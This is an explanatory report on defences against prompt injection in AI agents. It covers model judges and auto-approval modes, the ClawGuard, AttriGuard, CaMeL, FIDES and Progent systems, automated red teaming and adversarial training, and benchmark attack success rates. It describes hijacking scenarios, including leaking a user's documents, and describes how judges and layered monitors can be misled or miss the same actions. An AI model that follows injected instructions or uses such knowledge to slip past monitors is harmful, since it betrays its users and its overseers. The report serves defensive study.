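Anthropic tries to get a better trade-off by judging actions in two stages. A quick check gives a yes-or-no answer and blocks when in doubt. The same model then reasons at length about whatever the check flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. Because it can only release flagged actions, it also increased the share of harmful actions missed, from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped the user's instructions. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number"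 and advises against replacing careful human review with this system where the stakes are high.

Outside researchers found far more misses. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that a team from HKUST and ETH Zurich tested auto mode on 128 maintenance scenarios, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. The team counted every action the agent took, including those that auto mode allows without consulting the judge, such as edits inside the project folder. The scenarios also varied in how clearly the user had specified the task, and Anthropic found that its judge misread the user's consent more often than anything else.

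False-alarm rates depend just as heavily on the test. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, AlignmentCheck flagged about 88% of hijacked sessions in AgentDojo and 87% in AgentDrift. It flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in AgentDojo but 31.3% in AgentDrift, which includes harmless sessions meant to be hard to tell from attacks. A vendor's detection and false-alarm rates are therefore a poor guide to the rates a customer will see, unless the test resembled the customer's own work.

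### ClawGuard and AttriGuard

ClawGuard combines several of these checks. It turns the list of permitted resources into rules, applies them to every tool call and asks the user about unclear cases. A model judge also inspects each "skill", a reusable set of instructions for an agent, before its first use. Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard on five models in OpenClaw, an agent framework, using 1,734 attack scenarios from six benchmarks, and refused every action that would have needed the user's approval. The table gives average attack success rates across the five models, with one fixed attack per scenario.

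| Benchmark | Where the hostile text was | Scenarios | Attack success without ClawGuard | Attack success with ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Web and local content | 194 | 1.4% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Web and local content | 544 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| ChatInject | Web and local content | 194 | 3.1% | 0% |
| MCPTox | MCP tools | 438 | 37.9% | 10.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench | MCP tools | 280 | 23.4% | 5.4% |
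| SkillInject | Skills | 84 | 34.3% | 8.3% |

ClawGuard helped mostly by stopping attacks hidden in tools and skills, since those hidden in ordinary web pages and files rarely hijacked these models even without it. Agents are meant to follow instructions from tools and skills, which makes hostile ones harder to recognise. ClawGuard also helped weaker models most. On MCPSecurityBench, it cut the attack success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 68.9% to 12.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack without it.

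To measure ClawGuard's effect on ordinary work, the researchers gave the agents 1,278 tasks involving websites, operating systems and code. When every approval request was refused, the agents completed 87.4% as many tasks as they did without ClawGuard. With up to three approvals per task, they completed 95.1% as many. Completion fell most on web tasks, probably because they lead agents to more sites that were not on the original list.

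AttriGuard tries to determine what caused an agent to propose a tool call. Before each call, it rewrites all the outside text the agent has read, turning commands into descriptions. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text contains an instruction to send the report. AttriGuard then gives the rewritten text to the same model, with the earlier steps unchanged, and asks again for the next action. If the model no longer proposes the call, AttriGuard concludes that the outside text caused it and blocks it. If the model chooses the same tool with different details, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. In the email example, the agent would still have a reason to read mail after the rewriting, but probably not to send the tax documents.

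In the same 882 cases used to test the classifiers, AttriGuard reduced attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 16.9% to 0%. Without attacks, the agent completed 62 of 92 tasks with AttriGuard and 53 without it. The gain may be partly chance, but there is no sign that AttriGuard made this agent less useful. On Llama 3.3, the number of completed tasks fell from 55 to 50. AttriGuard roughly tripled the running time on both models. It also did better than three rival defences against adaptive attackers, but attackers with 200 attempts per case still succeeded in 6.6% of a smaller sample on Gemini.

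He et al. excluded another 62 attack cases in which the attacker needed no tool call or the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a to-do list. This is fair for a test of AttriGuard's method, which cannot separate the user's instructions from the document's in the second kind of case. But people do want agents to work through lists and act on messages, and AttriGuard offers little protection during those tasks.

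Both systems come from academic researchers, who used several models that are now far from the strongest. Anthropic commissioned a newer test of commercial products, in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% of the 720 attempts succeeded when Codex had full access, and 5.8% succeeded with Auto-review. With Anthropic's three newest models, an average of 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, or about two in 2,160 attempts, and none succeeded with it. Auto-review clearly helped Codex, but auto mode had almost nothing to stop because the models in Claude Code resisted nearly every attempt without it. OpenAI had already released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

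### A judge that attackers can mislead

A model judge is also a language model, so text can mislead it too. Meta warns that Llama Guard 4, its model for filtering harmful content, may be open to prompt injection, and recommends a separate product to detect such attacks. During red teaming, OpenAI found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues say they are fixing these cases, but do not expect this kind of system to offer guarantees.

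Defenders reply that the judge is harder to fool than the agent. The agent has to read strangers' messages to do its work, and its training rewards it for finishing the task. The judge can work without those messages and only has to approve or refuse actions. An attacker must therefore get the agent to request an action that looks legitimate to a judge that never saw the attacker's message. Anthropic's auto mode also limits how often a hijacked agent can try, by stopping and turning to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

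This is a good argument for withholding outside text from the judge, but some of that text can still reach it. The agent writes the tool calls that the judge reads, so an attacker who controls the agent can try to influence the judge through those calls. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) points out this route but does not test it.

The judge may also share the agent's weaknesses. ClawGuard uses the agent's own model to write its rules and inspect skills. When Zhao and colleagues tested it on suspicious skills from a public collection, the weakest agent avoided 41% of data thefts without ClawGuard and only 67% with it. They explain that a weak model sometimes mistakes malicious behaviour for part of the task. A company could use a stronger model as the judge, but each check would cost more.

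### Layers that miss the same attacks

Yang mainly tested whether different checks miss different actions, as calculations about layered defence assume. He collected 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which a guardrail should have blocked, and gave them to several model judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules. Two Claude models each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of these Claude models both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were independent.

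Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would perform equally well. He calculates it by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the two Claude models, that is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Every pair of judges was equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and every pairing of rules with a judge to between 1.8 and 2.1. Pairing judges from different companies was little better than pairing judges from the same one. Yang could not tell whether the judges miss the same actions because the models share a weakness or because those actions are hard for any language model to assess.

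The natural response is to combine different kinds of check, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all do. Yang's results support this, provided each check is good at its particular task. On a set of cloud-computing actions that the rules weren't written for, the rules missed 52.9%. Adding rules for cloud systems reduced their overall miss rate by a fifth, but the full set of checks stopped no more dangerous actions than before, because the judges already caught the ones the new rules caught.

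None of the dangerous actions in Yang's study came from an attacker who was adapting to the checks. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that a layered defence for chatbots stopped every conventional attack using a set of catastrophic-misuse requests, but often failed against attacks designed for layered defences.

A layer's value can also depend on whether someone is available to act on its warnings. One of Yang's judges, GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. If a careful reviewer handles those referrals, GPT-5.5 misses 1.4% of the dangerous actions, compared with 10.5% for the best Claude models. Without a reviewer, the referred actions go ahead and its miss rate rises to 9.8%, only slightly better than the best Claude model's 10.9%.

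## The case for automated attack testing and retraining

A guardrail does not make the agent's model any harder to hijack. Model developers can also change the model itself by attacking it at scale and training it on the attacks that worked. They hold that repeating this makes an agent steadily harder to hijack, even if no single round solves the problem. In the July 2026 test, the newest Claude models ignored nearly every injection, even without auto mode, which gives this view some support.

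A model that ignores a stranger's instructions has advantages over a guardrail that blocks them. The model carries on with the user's task, while a blocked action may leave it unfinished. The model can also resist attacks that produce no suspicious tool call, like the six that got past ClawGuard by making the agent slant a document or an assessment. A repair to the model reaches everyone who uses it, including small companies that would never buy a guardrail. Attacks can spread just as widely. Anthropic points out that an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes can hijack every agent that summarises it.

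### Attacker, target, judge and budget

An automated red-teaming system needs a model that writes attacks, a target to try them on, a judge that decides whether they worked, and a limit on the number of attempts. In the email example, the attacking model would write versions of the stranger's message. The target would be a copy of the agent with a fake mailbox, so that a successful attack harms nobody. After each attempt, the attacking model receives the result and tries again, until it reaches the limit.

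The simplest judge is a program that checks what happened, for instance whether the tax documents went to the outside address. Anthropic uses such a checker in its browser tests. A person or another model has to assess other outcomes, such as a misleading summary. Mistakes by the judge distort the training as well as the score. If the judge counts harmless behaviour as a hijacking, the developer will train the agent to avoid that behaviour, and the agent will never learn from a real hijacking that the judge overlooks.

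The number of attempts allowed strongly affects the result. Suppose each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. An attacker with k attempts then succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, that probability is 14% with 15 attempts and 87% with 200. Real attempts don't follow the formula exactly, as the results for Opus 4.5 showed, but a short search will usually miss attacks that a longer one would find, and developers can't use the missed attacks for retraining.

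### OpenAI's trained attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI described the automated attacker it uses to test the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker is a language model trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can try drafts in a simulator, which runs the agent on each draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, because it gives much more information about what to change than a pass or fail result would.

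OpenAI chose reinforcement learning to train its automated attacker partly because the harm it worries about takes many steps. If the goal is to make an agent transfer money from a bank account, the result is clear only at the end, and most attempts fail. Reinforcement learning can handle such late and infrequent rewards. It also lets OpenAI use more computing power to make more attempts, and it resembles how human attackers work, by trying things and keeping what succeeds. Because the attacker is built from one of OpenAI's strongest models, it should improve as those models do.

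According to OpenAI, most earlier automated red teaming found simple failures, such as getting an agent to produce a particular phrase or make one wrong tool call. OpenAI's new automated attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also used strategies that had not appeared in outside reports or in OpenAI's human red teaming of the same agent, which is a good argument for automating the work.

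OpenAI also claims an advantage over outside attackers. It has full access to its own models, knows how its defences work and can search for attacks at very large scale. Above all, its automated attacker can see the agent's reasoning. OpenAI does not show that reasoning to outsiders, who have to guess from the agent's behaviour why an attack failed.

These advantages help OpenAI find any particular weakness sooner, but it is competing with all outsiders at once. OpenAI began hardening Atlas long before its launch. But researchers quickly showed that a few words in a Google Docs file could change the browser's behaviour, according to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana reposted.

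### From a successful attack to a repair

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks that currently beat it. OpenAI continually trains new versions of the Atlas agent against its best automated attacker, prioritizing the attacks that still work. After the attacker found a new class of injections in late 2025, OpenAI trained a new model against them and released it to all Atlas users.

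OpenAI can also use the records of successful attacks to find gaps in its monitoring, in the safety instructions it places in the model's context, or in the safeguards around the agent. It plans to feed the techniques it sees in real attacks into the same system, so that an attack on one user can help protect others.

According to BusinessGhana, after the update the agent recognised the email that had earlier made it send the user's resignation, and warned the user. This shows the update worked on an attack OpenAI already knew about, but a spokesperson declined to say whether it had measurably reduced successful injections in general. OpenAI could in principle measure this by running the same attacker, with the same budget, against the old and new models, then repeating the test with an attacker that was not used to train either.

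OpenAI concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its stated aim is to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly, and the case for retraining is strongest when judged by that aim, because a developer can achieve it without finding every weakness. An attacker who needs two hundred attempts instead of two has to send more emails, gives the defender more chances to notice and may choose an easier target.

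### How resistance changed in 2026

Anthropic has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI declined to give. Its figures compare whole models, though, so the effect of training on attacks can't be separated from other changes between models. They are still the best evidence of progress, although the fullest public description of the method comes from OpenAI.

Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a benchmark of indirect injections. The security firm Gray Swan built the benchmark with British and American government institutes and several model developers. It contains 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses other tools or operates a computer through its graphical interface. Contestants had attacked frontier models in these scenarios, and the benchmark uses 1,130 of their attacks that worked well across different models. All of these attacks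 aim to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unwanted payment.

On this benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. With one attempt, they succeeded 0.5% and 0.2% of the time. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from any other company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran in their public versions, which may have included some.

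OpenAI's result fits the case poorly, because GPT-5.6 Sol hardly improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which had scored 20.8%, even though OpenAI had by then been describing its red-teaming system for months. However, OpenAI was describing its work on the agent in Atlas, while Gray Swan tested OpenAI's general models, which may not have had the same training.

Anthropic also tested its models against attacks refined over many attempts. The coding and computer-use attacks came from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Professional red teamers supplied the browser attacks. The table gives results for models that reason before they act, tested without guardrails.

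| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8: successful attempts | Opus 4.8: scenarios broken | Opus 5: successful attempts | Opus 5: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 7.03% | 23 | 0.56% | 13 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 7.14% | 7 | 0.54% | 1 |
| Browser use | 129 | 10 | 31.5% | 81 | 3.70% | 11 |

The share of attack attempts that succeeded fell by about 90% in every setting. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell less in the coding test, where an attacker who kept trying could still hijack Opus 5 in about a third of scenarios.

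With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that layered defences bring the success rate down to "~0", and The Decoder went further with the title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But the attackers in these tests had limited means. In the browser test, they had ten attempts per scenario. In the coding test, Gray Swan had trained Shade against earlier models before running it on the newest ones, so Shade could not learn Opus 5's particular weaknesses.

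### The same model against newer attacks

In September, Anthropic reported a new round of tests in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan's benchmark now had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, drawn from both earlier and more recent contests. The probability that an attack on Opus 5 would succeed within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Anthropic had not retrained Opus 5 between rounds, but the new tests ran with some of its general safety classifiers switched on, and these can pass a request to an older model. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%, and the lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

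Developers can fairly point out that Fable 5.1 did better on the enlarged benchmark than Opus 5 did on the original. The retest also shows how quickly a good score can become outdated when attackers keep inventing new attacks.

For a harder test, Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it in the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts in each. The next table compares the new version with the original. The last column adds prompt injection probes, Anthropic's guardrail for tool results.

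| Model | Original attacker: successful attempts | New attacker: successful attempts | New attacker: scenarios broken | New attacker with probes: successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |

Opus 5 looked nearly secure against one attacker and almost defenceless against another, in the same scenarios and with the same number of attempts. The low rates in the earlier tests therefore depended on the attacker as much as on the model. Testers can't conclude from even a long list of failures that a better search would find no more.

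Anthropic replies that the test unusually favours the attacker, which had practised on the same scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be caught. This defence is reasonable for a company's private agent but weaker for a product like Claude Code, because an attacker can subscribe and practise on their own copy.

Fable 5.1 resisted every attack it handled itself in the new test, which supports the developers' case. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as possible hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happened to about 64% of the requests, and they included every successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826. The classifier may have diverted the most aggressive attacks and left Fable 5.1 with easier ones, so its result isn't strictly comparable with those of other models. Still,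 the new attacker hijacked both Opus 5 and Fable 5 directly, which it never did with Fable 5.1.

It makes little difference to a user which model was hijacked. A classifier meant to prevent one kind of harm sent the work to a model that was easier to hijack, and roughly nine in ten of the attacks that reached it succeeded. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, doubted the approach when OpenAI announced it. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that red teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic" while the limits on what agents may do, and whose instructions they follow, stay unclear. This understates what red teaming can find, since OpenAI's attacker found long and unexpected attacks that people had missed. Results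 from the new version of Shade support his claim that the underlying dynamic hasn't changed, at least for models current in July.

Anthropic plans to make the stronger attacker its main coding test. Supporters of retraining would say the method is working as intended, because a security firm found the weaknesses and gave the developer a chance to fix them. A better test of their position will be how well later models resist attackers that were not used in their training.

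### Repairs that may not carry over

Developers can train an agent only in the settings they think to simulate, and resistance to attacks in one setting has often failed to predict resistance in another. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. In the July tests, attackers succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against the same model when it was coding, and in 29.7% when it was using a browser without guardrails. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, showed a similar gap. VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when it operated a graphical interface.

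Agents are still most vulnerable when they use graphical interfaces. On the September benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 in graphical computer use, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes the same pattern in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from October. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. However, it largely matched Anthropic's strongest models in a different test, which also covered computer use, along with coding, and used adaptive attackers.

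Even a change of settings can make a model easier to attack. Some models reason before they act, and customers can switch this off, for example to save time. In July, Anthropic reported that doing so made no real difference to how often attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in computer use. Gray Swan then found that reasoning had stayed on in the runs meant to test the model without it. When Anthropic corrected the test, attackers succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning and 3.57% without it, about twenty times as often.

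Opus 5.5, from late September, became more resistant to some prompt injections and less resistant to others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported there, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model became more resistant to instructions in web pages and tools, but less resistant to those in text that users paste in. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* also lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5 that developers should know about.

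This weakness would expose an employee who pastes a customer's email into a message and asks for a reply. The training itself may have caused it by teaching the model to distrust tool results but obey the user's message, including any instructions pasted into it. If so, the retraining moved part of the risk from tool results to user messages. That shift would be easy to miss, because most injection tests put the hostile text in content that the agent fetches.

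Developers have to establish resistance to attacks again for each new model, and they release new models often. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, Opus 5.5 in September and Haiku 5.5 in October. By 11 November, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next flagship's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Automation lets a developer run last month's attacks on this month's model with little effort, but finding the new model's own weaknesses takes a new search.

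### What a customer can buy

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model gives it tools, data and instructions that the model's developer has never tested. If repairs to the model don't reliably carry over to new settings, the company also needs someone, such as a commercial red-teaming service, to attack its own agent.

*Securing AI agents* (2026), by the consulting firm Milliman, describes one such test. Milliman built a fictional travel assistant for holidays in Cornwall and protected it with instructions and a check on what users asked. It then had DeepKeep, an Israeli security company, attack the assistant. An automated attacker ran realistic attacks in bulk, and DeepKeep's researchers carried out by hand the trickier ones that took several turns of conversation. DeepKeep worked only through the assistant's public interface, without seeing its code.

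DeepKeep reported nine findings, each with a record of the conversation and the steps to reproduce it. With these, a customer's engineers can repeat an attack after a repair and see whether it still works. The assistant had revealed its database queries, inserted false records, changed the structure of its hotel database and confirmed a free night that nobody had authorised. Milliman concluded that the assistant was not ready for real use.

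A developer can do much more with such a report than a customer can. OpenAI's attacker has access to the agent's reasoning, while DeepKeep saw only what any user would see. OpenAI can also use successful attacks to retrain the model. Milliman could rewrite the assistant's instructions, remove a tool, add a guardrail or switch to another model, but it couldn't train the model to resist the attacks. However, a customer can test the agent it will use with its real tools and permissions, which a developer has to guess at.

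Retraining would be the wrong fix for several of the findings. A travel assistant that answers questions about hotels doesn't need to change the structure of the hotel database. Milliman could remove that permission in its own software, and the attack would fail however the model responded. Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz made a broader version of this point about Atlas in the TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana carried. He called reinforcement learning only part of the picture and suggested thinking of an agent's risk as "autonomy multiplied by access".

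A customer should also look at what else the tester sells, because a company that sells both the test and the remedy has a reason to look for faults that its remedy can fix. DeepKeep also sells a firewall for AI agents, which Milliman tested after the red-teaming exercise. The firewall blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests, but Milliman did not say how many of each it had tried.

The firewall checked only what users typed, so it would have missed an attack that Milliman tried in a separate test. Milliman planted a false notice in one hotel's database record, and when a user later asked which hotels were available, the assistant replied that the rival hotels had lost their licences.

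## The case for limiting what an agent is allowed to do

Training makes an agent harder to hijack, and model judges catch some of the attacks that still work, but an attack that gets past both can use every permission the agent has. Some researchers and security officials therefore start by assuming that an attacker will eventually fool the model. They want fixed rules outside the model to control which actions go ahead, so that a fooled agent can do only limited damage.

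The best argument for limiting an agent's permissions is that attackers can keep trying. A model that resists 99% of attempts may still fail against an attacker who can try several hundred times. A rule that allows email only to the user's contacts works the same way every time, because it depends on the address and not on what the model has read. It would have applied equally to the attacker that hijacked Opus 5 in about nine out of ten attempts. An attacker can get past such a rule only by finding a mistake in it or a harmful action that it permits.

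### Planning for a hijacked agent

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took this position in December 2025, when David C advised developers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of prompt injection. Marking outside text as data makes an attack less likely to work. Filters that look for known hostile phrases help much less, because attackers can reword a phrase endlessly. David C also warned buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

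To limit the impact of an attack, designers should assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can, and should constrain the system's actions with safeguards that contain no language model. David C recommends giving a model only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger has no right to search the user's mailbox, so an agent shouldn't be able to search it while reading a stranger's email. The advice also includes logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries and the early ones may reveal the attack.

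The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, agrees that agent security "should not rely on detection alone". It identifies three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Stealing the tax documents requires all three, so a company could stop the theft by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, limiting which messages it can reach, or letting it write only to approved addresses.

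*Beyond guardrails* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, describes a similar rule, under which developers label each tool by the risks it brings and never let one agent combine all three. Red Hat cautions that this works only if the labels are right, and that attackers may later tamper with a trustworthy source.

A strict ban on the combination would rule out many useful products. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, looks things up in old mail and sends replies has all three abilities by design. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that tight limits make agents less useful and recommends adding classifiers, because fixed controls alone may not give the right balance between security and usefulness. Researchers have looked for more selective rules, mostly by borrowing ideas from the 1970s.

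### Least privilege, reference monitors and information-flow control

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. Permissions then have to change with the task, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as an open research problem. Granting access for one task and revoking it immediately afterwards is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

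A reference monitor is a program that checks every attempt to use a protected resource against a policy. James Anderson described it in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. As Narisetty and colleagues explain, the monitor has to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. In an agent, it checks the model's requests before they reach the tools. A language model would make a poor reference monitor because nobody can verify how it will respond to every possible input.

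Information-flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity, then restricts what that data may influence. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds of label, which are integrity labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted and confidentiality labels that mark it as public or secret. The labels carry over to anything made from the data, so a summary of a stranger's email is still untrusted. Least privilege might remove the agent's email tool, whereas information-flow control can keep the tool but restrict which data goes into an email and whose text may cause the agent to send one.

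### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates planning from reading. One model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted, Python-like language. To summarise unread mail, the program would fetch the messages, pass them to a second model to summarise, and display the result. The second model reads text written by strangers but has no tools.

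A special interpreter then runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and it checks these records against the security policy before every tool call. The stranger's message could distort the summary but could not make CaMeL send an email, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the message and included no sending step.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the injections it is meant to stop succeeded. A drop of seven percentage points is modest for that protection. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which would matter more to a company that runs agents all day, and developers have to rebuild an existing agent to use it.

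### FIDES

A program written in advance suits tasks with predictable steps. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025), lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes. FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it. For example, if only Anna and the user may read Anna's email, and only Ben and the user may read Ben's, then only the user may read a summary of the two.

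When a tool returns data that would make the agent's context less trusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also send a question about the contents to a second model that has no tools.

Some tasks require the planning model to use the second model's answer. If the user wants meeting requests added to the calendar, the planning model's next step depends on whether an email contains one. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no. A malicious email might still cause the wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry instructions. If the planning model reads the email itself, FIDES marks the whole context as untrusted. Ordinary code compares the labels with the policy before every tool call.

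In AgentDojo, with one fixed type of attack, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the 152 is weak evidence about current agents. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers discounted them after inspecting them. Across all the systems they tested, they discounted attacks that the rules had blocked, attacks that the rules permitted and attacks that only changed some text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, but it doesn't establish that no attack did harm.

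The next table shows how much the rules hindered agents when nobody was attacking. It gives the percentage of tasks they completed with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model also from 2024.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack messages | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

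Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which is fair for office work but not for banking or Slack. In more than 40% of tasks in those two groups, the right next step depends on outside text, as when an agent has to read a bill and follow its instructions. The rules block many of these tasks on purpose. Other failures came from the planning model mishandling variables, which better models do less often. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1.

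### One rule and three emails

Costa and colleagues published the rule that FIDES applied to each tool in these tests. It allows an agent to send an email that passes at least one of two tests:

- Every recipient may already read everything in the email, and the email contains no link from an untrusted source.
- The agent had no untrusted text in its context when it decided to send the email.

Suppose the agent in the running example opens the stranger's message and then tries to email the stranger the tax documents. The email fails the first test because the stranger isn't allowed to read the documents, and it fails the second because the stranger's text is already in the context. FIDES therefore blocks the email, however persuasive the stranger's message was.

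Now suppose the user tells the agent to do whatever the accountant asks in today's email. The accountant wants the tax documents sent to a colleague at the same firm. The agent has to open the message to learn this, and the colleague is not yet an allowed reader, so the agent's email to the colleague also fails both tests, and FIDES blocks a transfer that the user wanted. The rule cannot distinguish the two cases because in both an untrusted message has led the agent to send private documents to someone new. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for this kind of defence. CaMeL asks the user to approve the action in these cases.

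In a third case, the stranger wants payment rather than documents. The user asks the agent for a summary, and the only unread message is the stranger's, which persuades the agent to reply that the user accepts an invoice. The reply contains no link and only information that the stranger may already read, so it passes the first test and FIDES allows it.

A company could close this gap by requiring an email to pass both tests, as FIDES does when an agent adds people to a calendar event. Like aggrete's gateway rule, this would stop the agent from sending anything after it opened a stranger's message.

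### Progent

Progent applies least privilege to tool calls and does not track where data came from, so it can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools without changes to the agent's code. Each rule allows or forbids a particular tool under stated conditions, such as "allow Slack messages only to Alice", and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its system with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, and they allow the agent only to search for that email. The email contains a request to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The model proposes new rules that let the agent read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post messages. Once the agent has found the name, the model narrows the posting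 rule to messages addressed to the user. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and tells the agent to continue its task.

An attacker could try to trick the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore compares each new set of rules, or policy, with the old one using a solver, a program that can prove or disprove certain logical statements. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval.

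Against fixed attacks on agents running GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most of the AgentDojo attacks even without Progent, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

In these tests, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion. The solver's guarantee therefore can't explain the 1.0% rate, which was mostly due to the model that wrote the rules, because it rarely proposed the permissions attackers needed. Its first set of rules, written before the agent had read anything from outside, would alone have reduced the rate to 2.5%. When the researchers reviewed the rules as a security-conscious user would, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions,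 so such a user would have few to review.

### The June 2026 test with an adaptive attacker

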